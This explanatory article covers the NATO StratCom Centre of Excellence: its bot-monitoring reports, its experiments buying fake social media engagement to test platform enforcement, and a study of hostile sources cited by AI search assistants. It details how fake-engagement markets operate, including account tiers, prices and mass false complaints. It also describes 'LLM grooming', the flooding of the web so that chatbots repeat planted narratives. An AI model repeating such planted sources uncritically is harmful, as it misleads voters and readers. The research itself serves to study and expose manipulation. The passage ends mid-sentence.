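# The NATO StratCom Centre of Excellence in Riga and its research on bots and social media manipulation

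## The Riga centre and the market for fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE) is a research and training body in Riga, Latvia. It drafts military doctrine, runs courses and exercises, and publishes studies of how states and other actors try to shape opinion. "Strategic communications" is NATO's term for the coordinated use of its public diplomacy, press work, information operations and psychological operations to support the alliance's aims. Outside military circles, the centre is known for two lines of research on social media. The first is Robotrolling, a series of reports on the number of automated accounts writing about NATO in the Baltic states and Poland. The second is a series of experiments, begun in 2019, in which researchers buy fake likes, comments, views and followers and record how many the platforms remove. The experiments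 grew out of a 2018 study of companies that sell fake engagement.

### One foot in NATO

The centre began work in January 2014. On 1 July that year Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom signed the memorandums that established it, and it received NATO accreditation on 1 September, by the account of NATO StratCom COE. The Netherlands and Finland joined in 2016, Sweden in 2017, Canada in 2018, Slovakia in 2019, Denmark and the United States in 2020, Hungary in 2021 and Spain after that. The list on NATO StratCom COE's *About us* page stood at those sixteen states in August 2026, with France, Australia, Greece and Norway going through the joining procedure. (Finland and Sweden joined the centre years before they joined NATO, since the centres also admit partner countries.)

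The sponsoring states pay for the centre and supply its staff. A steering committee, on which each state has one vote, approves the budget and the programme of work. Latvia, as the host, appoints the chair, who is currently an official in its defence ministry.

NATO accredits the Riga centre but does not run it. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026) covers 30 such centres, on subjects from mountain warfare to military medicine, and the same rules apply to all of them. A centre needs the endorsement of NATO's Military Committee and the approval of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that coordinates the centres, then reassesses each one periodically. The sponsoring states pay the running costs, and the centre stays outside the NATO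 Command Structure. NATO cannot give the centre tasks, but it can request support, which the centre should put ahead of other work if its steering committee agrees and finds the resources.

A report from Riga is therefore not a NATO assessment. The centre says it "does not therefore speak for NATO" (NATO StratCom COE), and the notices at the front of its reports go further. *Falling Behind* (Bay and Fredheim, 2019), the write-up of the first purchase experiment, states that it does not represent the opinions or policies of NATO or of the centre. *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (Bay, Dek and colleagues, 2020) and *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) repeat the notice. Sixteen governments may have approved the programme of work, but that does not mean they endorsed any count of bots or removal rate. The reliability of the findings depends on the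 methods used. The centre is also hardly a neutral party, since its mission is to support NATO's communications and its sponsors have an obvious stake in research on Russian manipulation.

Journalists often overlook the distinction. The Star (2019), a Malaysian newspaper, reasonably referred to "Nato-affiliated researchers" but called their employer the "Nato Strategic Command Centre of Excellence", which wrongly places the centre inside NATO's command structure. The headline of Small Wars Journal's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) refers to a "2025 NATO Experiment", though the study's own title does not include the word NATO.

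Jānis Sārts has been the centre's director since July 2015, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's *Jānis Sārts* profile, and he was still its head on 5 December 2026, when Daily Baltic published *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex*. His team of experts comes from 17 nations, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. In December 2025, the newest audited accounts on NATO StratCom COE's *Annual Reports* page were for 2021. The centre organised 18 events and published more than 15 studies in 2025, and its main conference drew over 800 people.

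### The researchers and their contractors

A few names recur on the reports about bots and fake engagement. Sebastian Bay managed the 2018 market study and, with Rolf Fredheim, wrote up the early experiments. Fredheim also wrote for the Robotrolling series. Gundars Bergmanis-Korāts has managed the more recent rounds, starting with the one reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024).

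Contractors, largely Ukrainian, have done much of the practical work. Singularex, a social media analytics company in Kharkiv, did the research for the 2018 study and for the experiments of 2019 and 2020. Trementum Analytics, a company with bases in Kharkiv, Kyiv and Cambridge, was the contractor for the 2021 round, which Bay and Fredheim (2022) cover in *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022*. Trementum Research ran the experiments of 2024 and 2025. The cyber department of Ukraine's Security Service also contributed in 2024, as did Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit and Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, in 2025.

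### Bots, trolls and fake engagement

This research needs to distinguish several things that people often confuse. A bot is a social media account that posts or reacts mainly by software. It need not deceive anyone, and the Robotrolling counts include harmless automatic news feeds. A troll, in the same series, is an anonymous account that a person runs in coordination with others. An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it or why, whether a program or a person operates it. Fake engagement means bought likes, comments, views, shares or followers that reflect no real interest. Bay and Fredheim use the term "manipulation service provider" for a company that sells fake engagement.

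Inauthentic accounts vary widely in quality. Bay and Fredheim describe the lowest-quality ones as bots without pictures or posts, which cost a few cents each and which their makers expect to lose quickly. The highest-quality accounts have long histories and depend partly on human control. They can cost several hundred euros and often stay online for years. Buyers want either kind because people are more willing to trust and share something that many others seem to have liked.

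Fake engagement can also come from real people, so a platform that deleted every bot would still have some. NATO StratCom COE's *The Black Market for Social Media Manipulation* (2018) describes freelancers, usually in developing countries, who like and comment for pay. The simplest tasks go to people willing to work for less than a dollar an hour. On some exchanges, users trade likes for likes. Some sellers rely on malicious software, such as browser extensions that act without the user's permission.

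### A trade in the open

For the 2018 study, the centre and Singularex tried to map what a customer who wanted to wage information warfare could buy online. They found no evidence of a market for advanced influence operations on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software such as the Tor browser. They had assumed that the most advanced services would be there. Some dark-web sellers offered extras, such as hacking a chosen account, but prices were significantly higher than on the open web.

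NATO StratCom COE's explanation is that the sellers had no reason to hide. Selling likes broke the platforms' terms of service but was legal in most countries. An ordinary web search brought up a long list of suppliers, who used traceable domains and processed payments openly. Some advertised on Google and Bing. Companies that sold fake YouTube engagement bought ads from Google, which owns YouTube, and Bay and colleagues found this continuing two years later.

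These companies sold three grades of account. The cheapest were registered automatically, had no profile picture or verification, and were likely to be blocked by platforms. Mid-grade accounts had some basic user information and a verified phone number or e-mail address, and were mostly controlled automatically. The best accounts were at least a year old and had real friends and unique photographs, and many had belonged to real people before being hacked. Newcomers would struggle to find these without a personal referral. Besides likes and followers, some suppliers sold mass false complaints, which trigger a platform's moderation system against a target. Victims included activists and independent journalists.

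Price was a poor guide to quality. Sellers offered equivalent services at hugely different prices, and a bad service could cost as much as a good one, so the researchers called the market "largely dysfunctional". A year later Bay and Fredheim judged the market less harshly. The worst sellers kept the money and delivered nothing, but most orders arrived on time and roughly as described. The 2018 finding still complicates the later reports' habit of treating rising prices as a sign that a platform's defences are working. When buyers know so little and prices vary so much, prices may change for other reasons.

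### Russian suppliers, European shopfronts

The 2018 team found several layers of business behind the online shops. Developers write the software that controls large numbers of accounts at once. Other firms supply the accounts, and the phone numbers and internet connections that keep them running and make them harder to detect. Resellers run the shops, which are simple enough that customers need no technical skill. One popular software package the researchers examined had a staff of about 20, who offered video tutorials and round-the-clock support, and the business had an official account at a Russian bank.

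Its two main competitors were also Russian, as were "virtually all" of the major software and infrastructure providers that the team could identify. The team may have missed some suppliers, and because the study names no sellers, outsiders cannot easily check the attribution. The attribution covers only the companies' origin, and nothing in the study shows that the Russian state directs them.

In the 2019 experiment, the researchers ordered from 11 Russian sellers and from five elsewhere in Europe (two German, one French, one Italian and one Polish). These five charged more and were often less reliable. Different European sellers often delivered from the same inauthentic accounts, many of Russian or Ukrainian origin, so Bay and Fredheim concluded that they were reselling the work of the same Russian suppliers. On Twitter, the researchers found many accounts that each worked for five or more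 sellers. Reselling would also explain why customers so often received more or less than they had ordered, since the seller did not control the delivery.

By 2020 the supply chain was longer. European sellers typically depended on Russian software and infrastructure, and the Russian firms hired contractors in Asia for much of the manual labour, according to Bay and colleagues. The researchers had identified hundreds of sellers by then. The three they bought from claimed more than 17 million completed orders between them, and one reported 27 employees and over 190,000 regular customers. These figures come from the sellers, who have an incentive to inflate them. The number of sellers also overstates the number of independent operations, because many shops draw on the same accounts.

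### Why a seller's accounts reveal its customers

Good accounts take time and money to create, so suppliers reuse them for different customers. The same account may like a shop's page one day and praise a politician the next. This reuse makes the trade cheap to run, but it also gives researchers a way to investigate it. The researchers buy engagement for a post of their own that no real user has any reason to notice, so any account that likes it or comments on it must be one the seller controls. They can then check what else those accounts have liked, followed or commented on, much of which will be other people's orders. In 2019 the researchers spent €300 and exposed 18,739 accounts this way.

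For the same reason, a test on a harmless post provides evidence about harmful ones. If a platform takes no action against the accounts that filled the researchers' order, it also leaves in place whatever those accounts did for other buyers.

Tracing bought engagement through the accounts that deliver it has limits. A bought view generally can't be linked to a visible account, and platforms differ in how much of an account's history they show. In 2019 the team could examine accounts on Twitter, could see only page engagements on Facebook, checked a sample by hand on Instagram and had no way to examine accounts on YouTube. In 2020 only Twitter gave enough access. An account's history can also include unpaid activity, such as a freelancer's own likes, those of a hacked account's rightful owner, or innocent activity that a careful operator may add as camouflage.

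### The buyers

With this method Bay and Fredheim arrived at the most quoted figure about the market, that more than 90 per cent of purchased engagement serves commercial purposes. They present it as an assessment and show no calculation behind it, but their observations lend it some support. Instagram influencers were prominent customers, and some had contracts with major international brands, which were in effect paying for audiences that did not exist.

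As many as four in five of the accounts they traced on Facebook had also engaged with political content to some extent. This is compatible with the 90 per cent figure, which counts engagements rather than accounts. An account that had liked 500 commercial pages and one political page would be among the four in five, though nearly all its engagement was commercial. The accounts had delivered engagement to 721 political pages and 52 government pages, including the official accounts of two presidents and the page of a European political party. Most of the political targets were outside the West. At least one account was a known pro-Kremlin bot.

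None of this proves that the politicians bought the engagement on their posts. Anyone can order likes for someone else's posts, and Bay and Fredheim had themselves bought engagement for old posts by the European commissioners Věra Jourová, Jyrki Katainen and Margrethe Vestager.

In 2020 Bay and colleagues followed one network of Twitter accounts for a week and found it promoting 71 different topics. Cryptocurrency advertisements dominated the financial material. The network also promoted pornography, gambling, chili sauce and a firm in St Petersburg that installs monuments. Its political material included posts for Joe Biden and for Donald Trump, conspiracy theories about the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and disinformation about COVID-19 that attracted few or no real users. Bay and colleagues concluded that political actors were making only "minor forays"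 into a commercial market. One week on one platform is weak evidence about the whole market, but the finding agrees with the 2019 picture.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that political use of the accounts has grown every year, and they saw a marked increase in military and pro-China themes, although cryptocurrency scams and commercial promotion still made up most of what the accounts amplified in autumn 2025. Sellers now take payment mainly in cryptocurrency, which allowed investigators to estimate the income of two of them. Between November 2023 and November 2025, a seller in Russia received an estimated $265,261 and one in the United Kingdom about $123,714, or roughly $11,000 and $5,000 a month. The true sums could be higher, because the investigators could reliably trace only four of the experiment's ten payments from end to end.

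## Robotrolling and the monitoring of bots in the Baltics and Poland

Robotrolling began in 2017 as a quarterly report that covered only Twitter. For NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2017. Issue 1* (2017), Rolf Fredheim collected tweets from 1 March to 30 August that mentioned NATO and at least one of the four countries hosting its troops: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Excluding retweets, he collected about 32,000 tweets from 11,600 users, and a third of the tweets were in Russian.

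He judged that 70 per cent of the accounts writing in Russian were mainly automated, compared with 28 per cent of those writing in English. These automated accounts produced about 84 per cent of the Russian-language messages and 46 per cent of the English ones.

The country figures show where the 84 per cent comes from. Estonia drew 4,200 Russian-language tweets, of which bots wrote 87 per cent. For Latvia the figures were 2,600 and 85 per cent, for Poland 1,800 and 80 per cent, and for Lithuania 1,600 and 81 per cent. That makes roughly 8,600 bot tweets out of 10,200, or 84 per cent. (A chart caption in the same issue puts the mean at 86 per cent, which these numbers don't reproduce.)

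Estonia had more than two and a half times as many of these tweets as Lithuania, yet the bot shares for the four countries were within seven percentage points of each other. Fredheim's statement that Estonia "bore the brunt" of the bot activity therefore mainly reflects the number of Russian-language tweets about Estonia, where the arrival of British troops and American F-35 aircraft was in the news. The bot share was high for all four countries, which suggests a general problem on Russian-language Twitter more than a campaign against one country. Fredheim himself thought the pollution might be typical of the platform. Excluding bots, there were only about 1,600 Russian-language tweets, or nine a day.

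### What counted as a bot

According to NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling FAQ* (2017), there is no clear divide between bots and genuine accounts, because many accounts are partly automated. The Robotrolling series therefore counts "bot-like activity", meaning anything a computer could have done. This includes the activity of a person who pastes the same headlines all day. The centre considers it unimportant whether a person or a bot runs such an account, since in its view the account deceives people either way.

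That argument doesn't apply to everything in the count. Media outlets and institutions run harmless news feeds under their own names. These feeds deceive nobody, and Fredheim acknowledged that they partly explained the high numbers. The most common type of bot copied headlines from online media. Others used commercial services to post every new article from chosen outlets, or posed as fictitious news organisations and plagiarised real ones.

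In the issue, Fredheim did not list the features his classifier used or give its error rate. He did write that the crudest Russian networks stood out because dozens of virtually identical accounts tweeted the same text at the same moment. Many of these accounts dated from 2011 or 2012, so Twitter had left them up for more than five years, while it tended to ban busy English-language bots within weeks or months. His impression that Twitter policed Russian less effectively than English is easier to accept than the exact percentages, because spotting near-identical accounts doesn't require a finely tuned classifier.

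Fredheim described the "vast majority" of the bot activity as apolitical spam and said there was no large coordinated bot campaign during the six months. bne IntelliNews' *Russian "bots" dominate Twitter discourse on Nato presence in Eastern Europe* (2017) described the English-language bots as "traceable to Moscow", but Fredheim had not traced any of them to Moscow, and he called most of the high-volume English-language bots lone actors. He did see an indirect political effect. Since the Russian state directly or indirectly controls most Russian media, even a spam bot that copies headlines spreads material the state approves of.

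In *Detecting Bots on Russian Political Twitter*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2017) applied several classifiers together to accounts from 2014 and 2015 and concluded that a primary use of bots in Russia was to manipulate search rankings. Spreading content to human readers may therefore not have been the bots' purpose.

### The political share

In NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2017. Issue 2* (2017), which covers August to October, Fredheim tried to distinguish political bots from other bots. He reasoned that automatic news feeds and bots that copy headlines indiscriminately should be spread evenly across subjects, so an excess in one place or period needs another explanation. He found that bots posted a larger share of the Russian-language messages about Estonia and Latvia than of those about Lithuania and Poland, and that for all four countries their share was about ten percentage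 points higher in the spring than in the autumn. The data also contained spam-marketing accounts of a type that may be for hire, which had been more active in the spring and more likely to tweet about Latvia and Estonia.

From this he estimated that political actors' bots had produced 5 to 15 per cent of the Twitter activity about NATO's presence in Latvia and Estonia between March and July 2017. He published no formula for the estimate. Its main weakness is that it assumes harmless automation stays steady. Accounts that copy headlines post more when there are more headlines, and there were many troop arrivals and exercises to report in the spring of 2017. If human users did not increase their posting as much, the bot share would have risen even if nobody had commissioned any tweets. Even so, 5 to 15 per cent is a better guide to political manipulation than the 84 per cent figure, which was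 not an estimate of it.

Bot activity fluctuated sharply, from more than 2,000 messages about Estonia and NATO in March 2017 to 52 in October. In September, when Russia held its large Zapad exercise, Russian-language accounts barely mentioned it in connection with NATO's presence. The effort went into English-language content, where links to the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made up 16 per cent of the total from mid-August to the end of September. Bots helped to promote these links. Fredheim noticed that the RT articles played down Zapad and turned attention to NATO's own exercises, a message meant only for Western readers.

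### The decline of the crude bot

The bot shares then fell quickly. Each pair of figures below gives the share of accounts the centre judged to be automated, then the share of messages those accounts wrote.

| Period | Russian: accounts / messages | English: accounts / messages |
|---|---|---|
| March–August 2017 | 70% / 84% | 28% / 46% |
| August–October 2017 | 60% / 70% | 39% / 52% |
| November 2017–January 2018 | 42% / 55% | 24% / 31% |
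| May–July 2018 | 36% / 49% | 14% / 19% |

The apparent rise in English-language bots during 2017 is mostly due to a corrected estimate. By the second issue of Robotrolling, Fredheim had concluded that the first issue undercounted these bots and that 36 per cent was a better estimate than 28 per cent.

In NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2018. Issue 1* (2018), Fredheim compared Twitter with VKontakte (VK) to test whether bot activity on Twitter had fallen because the platform removed bots or because interest in NATO's eastern flank had faded. VK, a Russian social network, was unlikely to face the same pressure to remove bots. From September 2017 to January 2018, posts about NATO on VK and human activity on Twitter held steady, and only Twitter's bot activity declined, so he attributed the decline to Twitter's removal of bots. The control was sensible, but he had not yet separated bots from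 people on VK, so a stable total could hide changes in the mix.

Some of the activity now came from trolls. In March 2017, 15 per cent of the tweets in the sample addressed another user directly. By January 2018, more than half of the Russian tweets and over 30 per cent of the English ones did. A talk show on Russia's Channel One, *Vremya Pokazhet* ("Time Will Show"), had begun inviting viewers to tweet comments, which then scrolled across the screen. Many came from accounts with randomly generated names that at first only tweeted at the show. Fredheim classed most of these accounts as fakes run by people. He also attributed part of the increase to Twitter's decision in September 2017 to let users tag up to 50 others in a post and to make such posts more visible.

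The troll category is harder to defend than the bot category. In NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2018. Issue 3* (2018), Fredheim and John Gallacher attributed 44 per cent of the English-language messages in July 2018, the month of a contentious NATO summit, to anonymous accounts run by people, compared with an average of 25 per cent since March 2017. In a sample of anonymous posts, four in ten came from ardent supporters of Donald Trump and two in ten from his passionate opponents. Fredheim and Gallacher accepted that people have legitimate reasons for staying anonymous, but still took the totals as a sign that fake human activity was growing. Real Americans using pseudonyms to argue about their president would have produced similar figures.

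The decline was uneven after 2018. Bots wrote 55 per cent of the Russian-language messages in May to July 2019, six percentage points more than in the same months of 2018. These figures come from *Bots on the Ground* (2019), in which the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT relays a summary by the EU's campaign against disinformation. Accounts that posted only headlines or links still made up over a quarter of the Russian-language bots. More of the other bots now posed as news outlets, probably because Twitter was less likely to remove bots that did.

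The early-2020 issue of NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2020) reported the lowest Russian-language bot activity on Twitter so far, while English-language bots were about three times as active as usual around the NATO leaders' meeting in London. The fourth issue that year (NATO StratCom COE, 2020) put bots at 15 per cent of users on Russian-language Twitter and 19 per cent on VK. These were the lowest figures the centre had observed, largely because protests in Belarus had drawn many genuine users into discussions of NATO, which reduced the bots' share. *Robotrolling 1/2021* (Fredheim and Van Sant, 2021) reported that both the number of bots and the volume of their messages had dropped, but so had authentic discussion.

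For years, bot activity peaked around military exercises, and LRT reports the centre's view that fake accounts systematically amplify pro-Kremlin coverage whenever one takes place. But the first issue of Robotrolling shows that human accounts followed the same timeline, which makes the peaks weaker evidence of direction. Exercises make news and headline-copying bots repeat it, so the peaks would appear even if no one directed the bots. Evidence that someone directed the accounts has to come from what they promoted, as with the RT links of September 2017.

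### How far to trust the classifier

The centre published one check of its classifier in 2018, after Twitter released a list of accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" in St Petersburg. Of these accounts, 26 had posted about NATO in the Baltics and Poland. The classifier had marked 24 as bots and the other two as anonymous humans. Fredheim and Gallacher called the 24 correct. But Twitter's list only identified who ran the accounts, and the agency was known for employing people to write posts, so the accounts are a questionable benchmark for detecting automation. The test also used only known fakes, so it can't show how often the classifier mistook ordinary people for bots.

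Such mistakes are the main published objection to automatic bot detection. Most of the evidence concerns Botometer, a tool that academics once used widely, rather than the centre's own classifier. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) examined Botometer's performance over time and concluded that, in most studies that rely on it, researchers will unknowingly count many humans as bots and many bots as humans. *Don't blame it on the bots*, a blog post by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, cites tests in which Botometer classed roughly half the members of the US Congress as bots and mislabelled 18 per cent of Reuters journalists. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) extends the criticism to how researchers select data, train models and publicise results.

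Errors of this kind would distort Robotrolling's later figures more than its first ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the centre's classifier caught every bot but also mislabelled 18 per cent of humans. If the true share of bots is *p*, the measured share is *p* + 0.18(1 − *p*). A measured 70 per cent then means a true share of about 63 per cent, so the 2017 headline figure would change little. A measured 28 per cent means a true share of only about 12 per cent. The 15 per cent measured in late 2020 is lower than the 18 per cent that the classifier would report if there were no bots at all. The centre's real error rate may have been much lower, but without knowing it, nobody can say how many of the accounts in the low readings were bots.

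Twitter's *Update Russian Interference in 2016 Election Bots and Misinformation*, published in September 2017, objected on other grounds, arguing that outside studies systematically understate the company's enforcement. Researchers collect tweets through a data feed as users post them, and the feed does not show the action Twitter often takes shortly afterwards. The company added that its default filters, active for more than 97 per cent of users, kept low-quality posts out of sight. Twitter did not name Robotrolling, but both points apply to it. Fredheim counted what accounts posted and had no measure of how many people saw it. But Twitter's reply does not explain the accounts that had been spamming since 2011. In the same statement, the company agreed that Russia and other post-Soviet states had long been a primary source of automated content.

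The centre responded mostly by refining its categories. It had warned from the start that a sample of tweets about military activity in four countries does not represent Twitter as a whole. By mid-2018 it was separating news bots from bots that pretended to be private citizens. Bots of all kinds sent 49 per cent of Russian-language messages, and those posing as private citizens sent roughly 35 per cent, which is the more useful figure for readers worried about deception.

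### From Robotrolling to the Virtual Manipulation Brief

In October 2022, the centre launched the *Virtual Manipulation Brief*, a successor to *Robotrolling* with a wider remit. It covers Russian discourse about NATO in general and the online campaigns against Ukraine. The first issue dealt with the effect of EU sanctions and Russian propagandists' move to Telegram.

The wider scope made it harder to compare results over long periods. In *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2023/1*, Fredheim (2023) measured the percentage of automated posts about NATO on each platform, but he now left out posts in VK groups, which typically made up about half of the total. These figures should not be compared directly with the 84 per cent from 2017. Most of that issue concerned how generative AI would affect social media analysis. The next issue, in December 2023, covered fabricated images and synthetic audio in the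 war between Israel and Hamas, according to Markolo, the research firm that had contributed to the June issue. In April 2026, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) took up AI-powered disinformation in *Beyond Spam Bots*, whose title refers to the type of account that Robotrolling had started by counting.

Latvia is no longer Russia's top priority for information operations because larger allies offer bigger effects, Jānis Sārts told a Latvian podcast in December 2026 (Daily Baltic reported the interview). As an example of how fast such operations now move, he said in Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026) that a major campaign to blame Ukraine instead of Russia began four hours after 19 drones entered Poland in September 2025.

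### What AI assistants cite

The newest study in this line of work, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), examines AI search assistants, which search the web and write an answer with references, rather than social media accounts. The title refers to a suspected Russian tactic of flooding the web with articles so that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, absorb and repeat them. Suspicion has centred on a network of sites called Pravda. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that chatbots repeated its narratives in 33 per cent of answers in tests by the monitoring company NewsGuard.

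In a small test for Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five free chatbots, and found references to Russian-funded or Kremlin-friendly sites in the answers of four. Bergmanis-Korāts and his co-authors later collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026 from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, and checked which sources each answer cited. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of the answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The figures varied substantially between assistants.

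The result does not support the grooming theory. Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The hostile citations also did not become more frequent as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore blame the way assistants retrieve sources in Russian. When they repeated the exercise for Sweden's 2026 election, where the media landscape is very different, the Russian-language figure was 20.9 per cent. They attribute the higher Latvian figure to Latvia's Russian-language media environment, which Moscow has spent years trying to influence.

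Pravda's 1 per cent is stronger evidence than the flat trend, because someone who had been placing content online for years would not need to increase their activity before polling day.

Other researchers also doubt the grooming theory but prefer a different explanation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes such citations to "data voids", subjects on which credible outlets have published little, so that a search returns whatever is left. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about seven in ten of their answers on such subjects. In the Latvian data, however, hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Both findings can be true, because GDI looked for voids, while the Riga team asked about an election that journalists had covered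 heavily.

The effect of language is also less certain than the Latvian figures suggest. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine and found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of the answers. The language of the question made only a marginal difference, according to Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs. But ISD asked its questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and not in Russian, the language in which Russian state media publish most.

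The 34.6 per cent figure for citations is not a rate of disinformation, because the Riga team judged the answers generally factual, and linking to a Russian ministry for what the ministry said is ordinary sourcing. The team criticised the assistants for rarely telling readers that a source belonged to a state. It did not measure how many Latvian voters asked an assistant such questions, followed the links or changed their minds. The figure also depends on someone's judgement of where influence begins, since the category includes sources a state merely "influences", much as the bot counts of 2017 depended on where Fredheim drew the line between a person and a program.

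## Buying fake engagement to test the platforms, 2019 to 2025

Unlike Robotrolling, the purchase experiments don't depend on a classifier, because the researchers bought the fake likes and comments and know which ones they are. They then track how many each platform removes on its own.

### How the test works

The researchers post trivial content from their own fake accounts, buy engagement for it and record how quickly it arrives. Where a platform shows who liked or commented, they list the accounts responsible. About four weeks later they count how much of the engagement is still online and how many of the accounts still exist. Finally, they report a random sample of the accounts, typically about 100, to the platform and check how many it removes.

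The researchers use the results to score each platform on seven criteria: blocking the creation of fake accounts, removing fake accounts, removing fake engagement, the price of manipulation, the speed of delivery, the response to reports, and the company's openness about its enforcement. High prices and slow delivery count in a platform's favour. In 2020, openness replaced a criterion on whether platforms undid the past activity of accounts they had deleted, which Bay and colleagues found increasingly difficult to assess.

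The team considered it unethical to test whether bought engagement sways a real political debate, because that would interfere with genuine discussion. The researchers therefore use apolitical posts on their own accounts and watch for reactions from real users. They made exceptions for a few posts by European commissioners in 2019 and, with permission, by two US senators in 2020. In the early years, they also limited their spending to about €300 a round to avoid supporting the sellers more than necessary.

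### The first two rounds

The first round began in May 2019, around the European Parliament elections, when the companies had promised to be especially vigilant. Bay and Fredheim paid 16 sellers a total of €300 for engagement on 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. They received 54,380 fake engagements, and four in five were still online four weeks later. Twitter had removed about half of the likes and retweets, while Instagram had removed only 1 per cent of the likes. The researchers then reported 100 of the accounts they had identified on each platform. Three weeks later, Facebook had removed 12, Twitter and Instagram three each, and YouTube none, so over 95 per cent of the 400 reported accounts were still active.

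In autumn 2020 Bay, Fredheim and their co-authors spent another €300, but used only three sellers, chosen for reliability, and added TikTok to the test. They received 337,768 engagements on 39 posts, and more than 98 per cent of the engagements were still online after four weeks.

That figure mostly reflects views, which made up 323,202 of the 337,768 engagements. Deleting everything else would still have left 96 per cent of the total. Views are the cheapest kind of engagement, at about €0.11 per 1,000 on TikTok, and Bay and colleagues found that only YouTube countered them to any significant extent. Of the 14,566 other engagements, just over 80 per cent remained.

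The mix changed again in every later round:

| Round | Posts | Sellers | Fake engagements | Share that were views | Still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 105 | 16 | 54,380 | 37% | about 80% |
| 2020 | 39 | 3 | 337,768 | 96% | over 98% |
| 2021 | 46 | 3 | 114,061 | 82% | over 96% |
| 2022 | 44 | 5 | 27,309 | 58% | over 93% |
| 2024 | 44 | 6 | 24,258 | 34% | 86% |
| 2025 | 126 | 10 | 99,045 | 28% | no overall figure |

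The share of fake engagement still online fell in every round from 2020 to 2024. This could have happened without any change in enforcement, because views, which platforms remove least, also came to make up a smaller share of the total. In 2021 the overall figure fell from 98 to 96 per cent, while the share of likes, comments and shares that survived rose from just over 80 to over 86 per cent, by Bay and Fredheim's count. The 2019 figure isn't comparable with the later ones because it includes 5,100 followers and they include none. Platforms removed about half of the fake followers, far more than of most other types.

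The count after four weeks also understates how much the platforms removed, because it includes the sellers' replacements. On Facebook in 2020, removals peaked after about two weeks, and the sellers then replaced what was missing.

### Platform by platform

The figures for individual platforms are more useful than the totals, although both depend on the mix of engagement bought. The table shows the percentage of fake engagement still online after four weeks.

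| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 97 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 79 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 74 | 83 | 82 | 62 | 43 |
| Instagram | 92 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| TikTok | 100 | 85 | 97 | 100 | 68 or 83 |
| VK | – | 100 | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| YouTube | 97 | 92 | 90 | 79 | 56 |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100 |

YouTube improved in every round, and X in every round since 2021. TikTok's record shows why a single result is weak evidence. In 2021 TikTok removed 15 per cent of the fake engagement, up from almost nothing, and Bay and Fredheim presented this as proof that effort works. A year later 97 per cent of the fake engagement survived, and in 2024 practically all of it did. The researchers spread 44 to 46 posts over six platforms, so each of these figures rests on only seven or eight posts, if they were divided evenly.

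Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* that the platforms had become worse overall at preventing manipulation. For the 2022 round, they had spent €168 with three Russian sellers, one Indian and one Nigerian. In the 2024 round, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought nearly as much engagement for €58. They also began measuring the share of ordered engagement that a platform initially lets through. Every platform let through all the likes, and some sellers delivered more than was ordered. X let through about half of the comments and 43 per cent of the shares, the lowest rates of any platform.

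### The 2025 round

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published the results of the latest round on 30 January 2026. Between September and November 2025 they bought engagement for 126 posts on 28 accounts they ran, and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it, more than four times as many as in 2024. They added Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, as the seventh platform. About 76.5 per cent of the order arrived within 72 hours, down from 96 per cent in 2024.

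Their headline result is that the platforms removed 50.4 per cent of the identified accounts within five weeks, the highest rate so far. This is the average of the seven platforms' removal rates, with each platform weighted equally regardless of how many of the 30,011 accounts were on it. VK removed 96 per cent, X 82, YouTube and Bluesky 55 each, Facebook 39, Instagram 22 and TikTok 4. Without VK and Bluesky, the average drops to about 40 per cent.

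Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compare the 50.4 per cent with 13 per cent in 2024, 14 in 2022 and 20 in 2021. The reports on those rounds gave 15, 16 and 25 per cent. The lower numbers come from adding up the rates of the six platforms tested in those years and dividing by seven, the number tested in 2025. For 2024 the six rates add up to 92, which divided by seven is 13. A fairer comparison leaves out VK and Bluesky. The average for the other five platforms rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which is still a large improvement, though the researchers waited five weeks in 2025 instead of four.

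VK is the least predictable of the seven. It removed about 70 per cent of the identified accounts in 2021, 50 in 2022, 2 in 2024 and 96 in 2025. The researchers suggest that the 2025 jump may fit a wider tightening of digital control, but say the experiment can't establish the cause.

The report contains several other inconsistencies:

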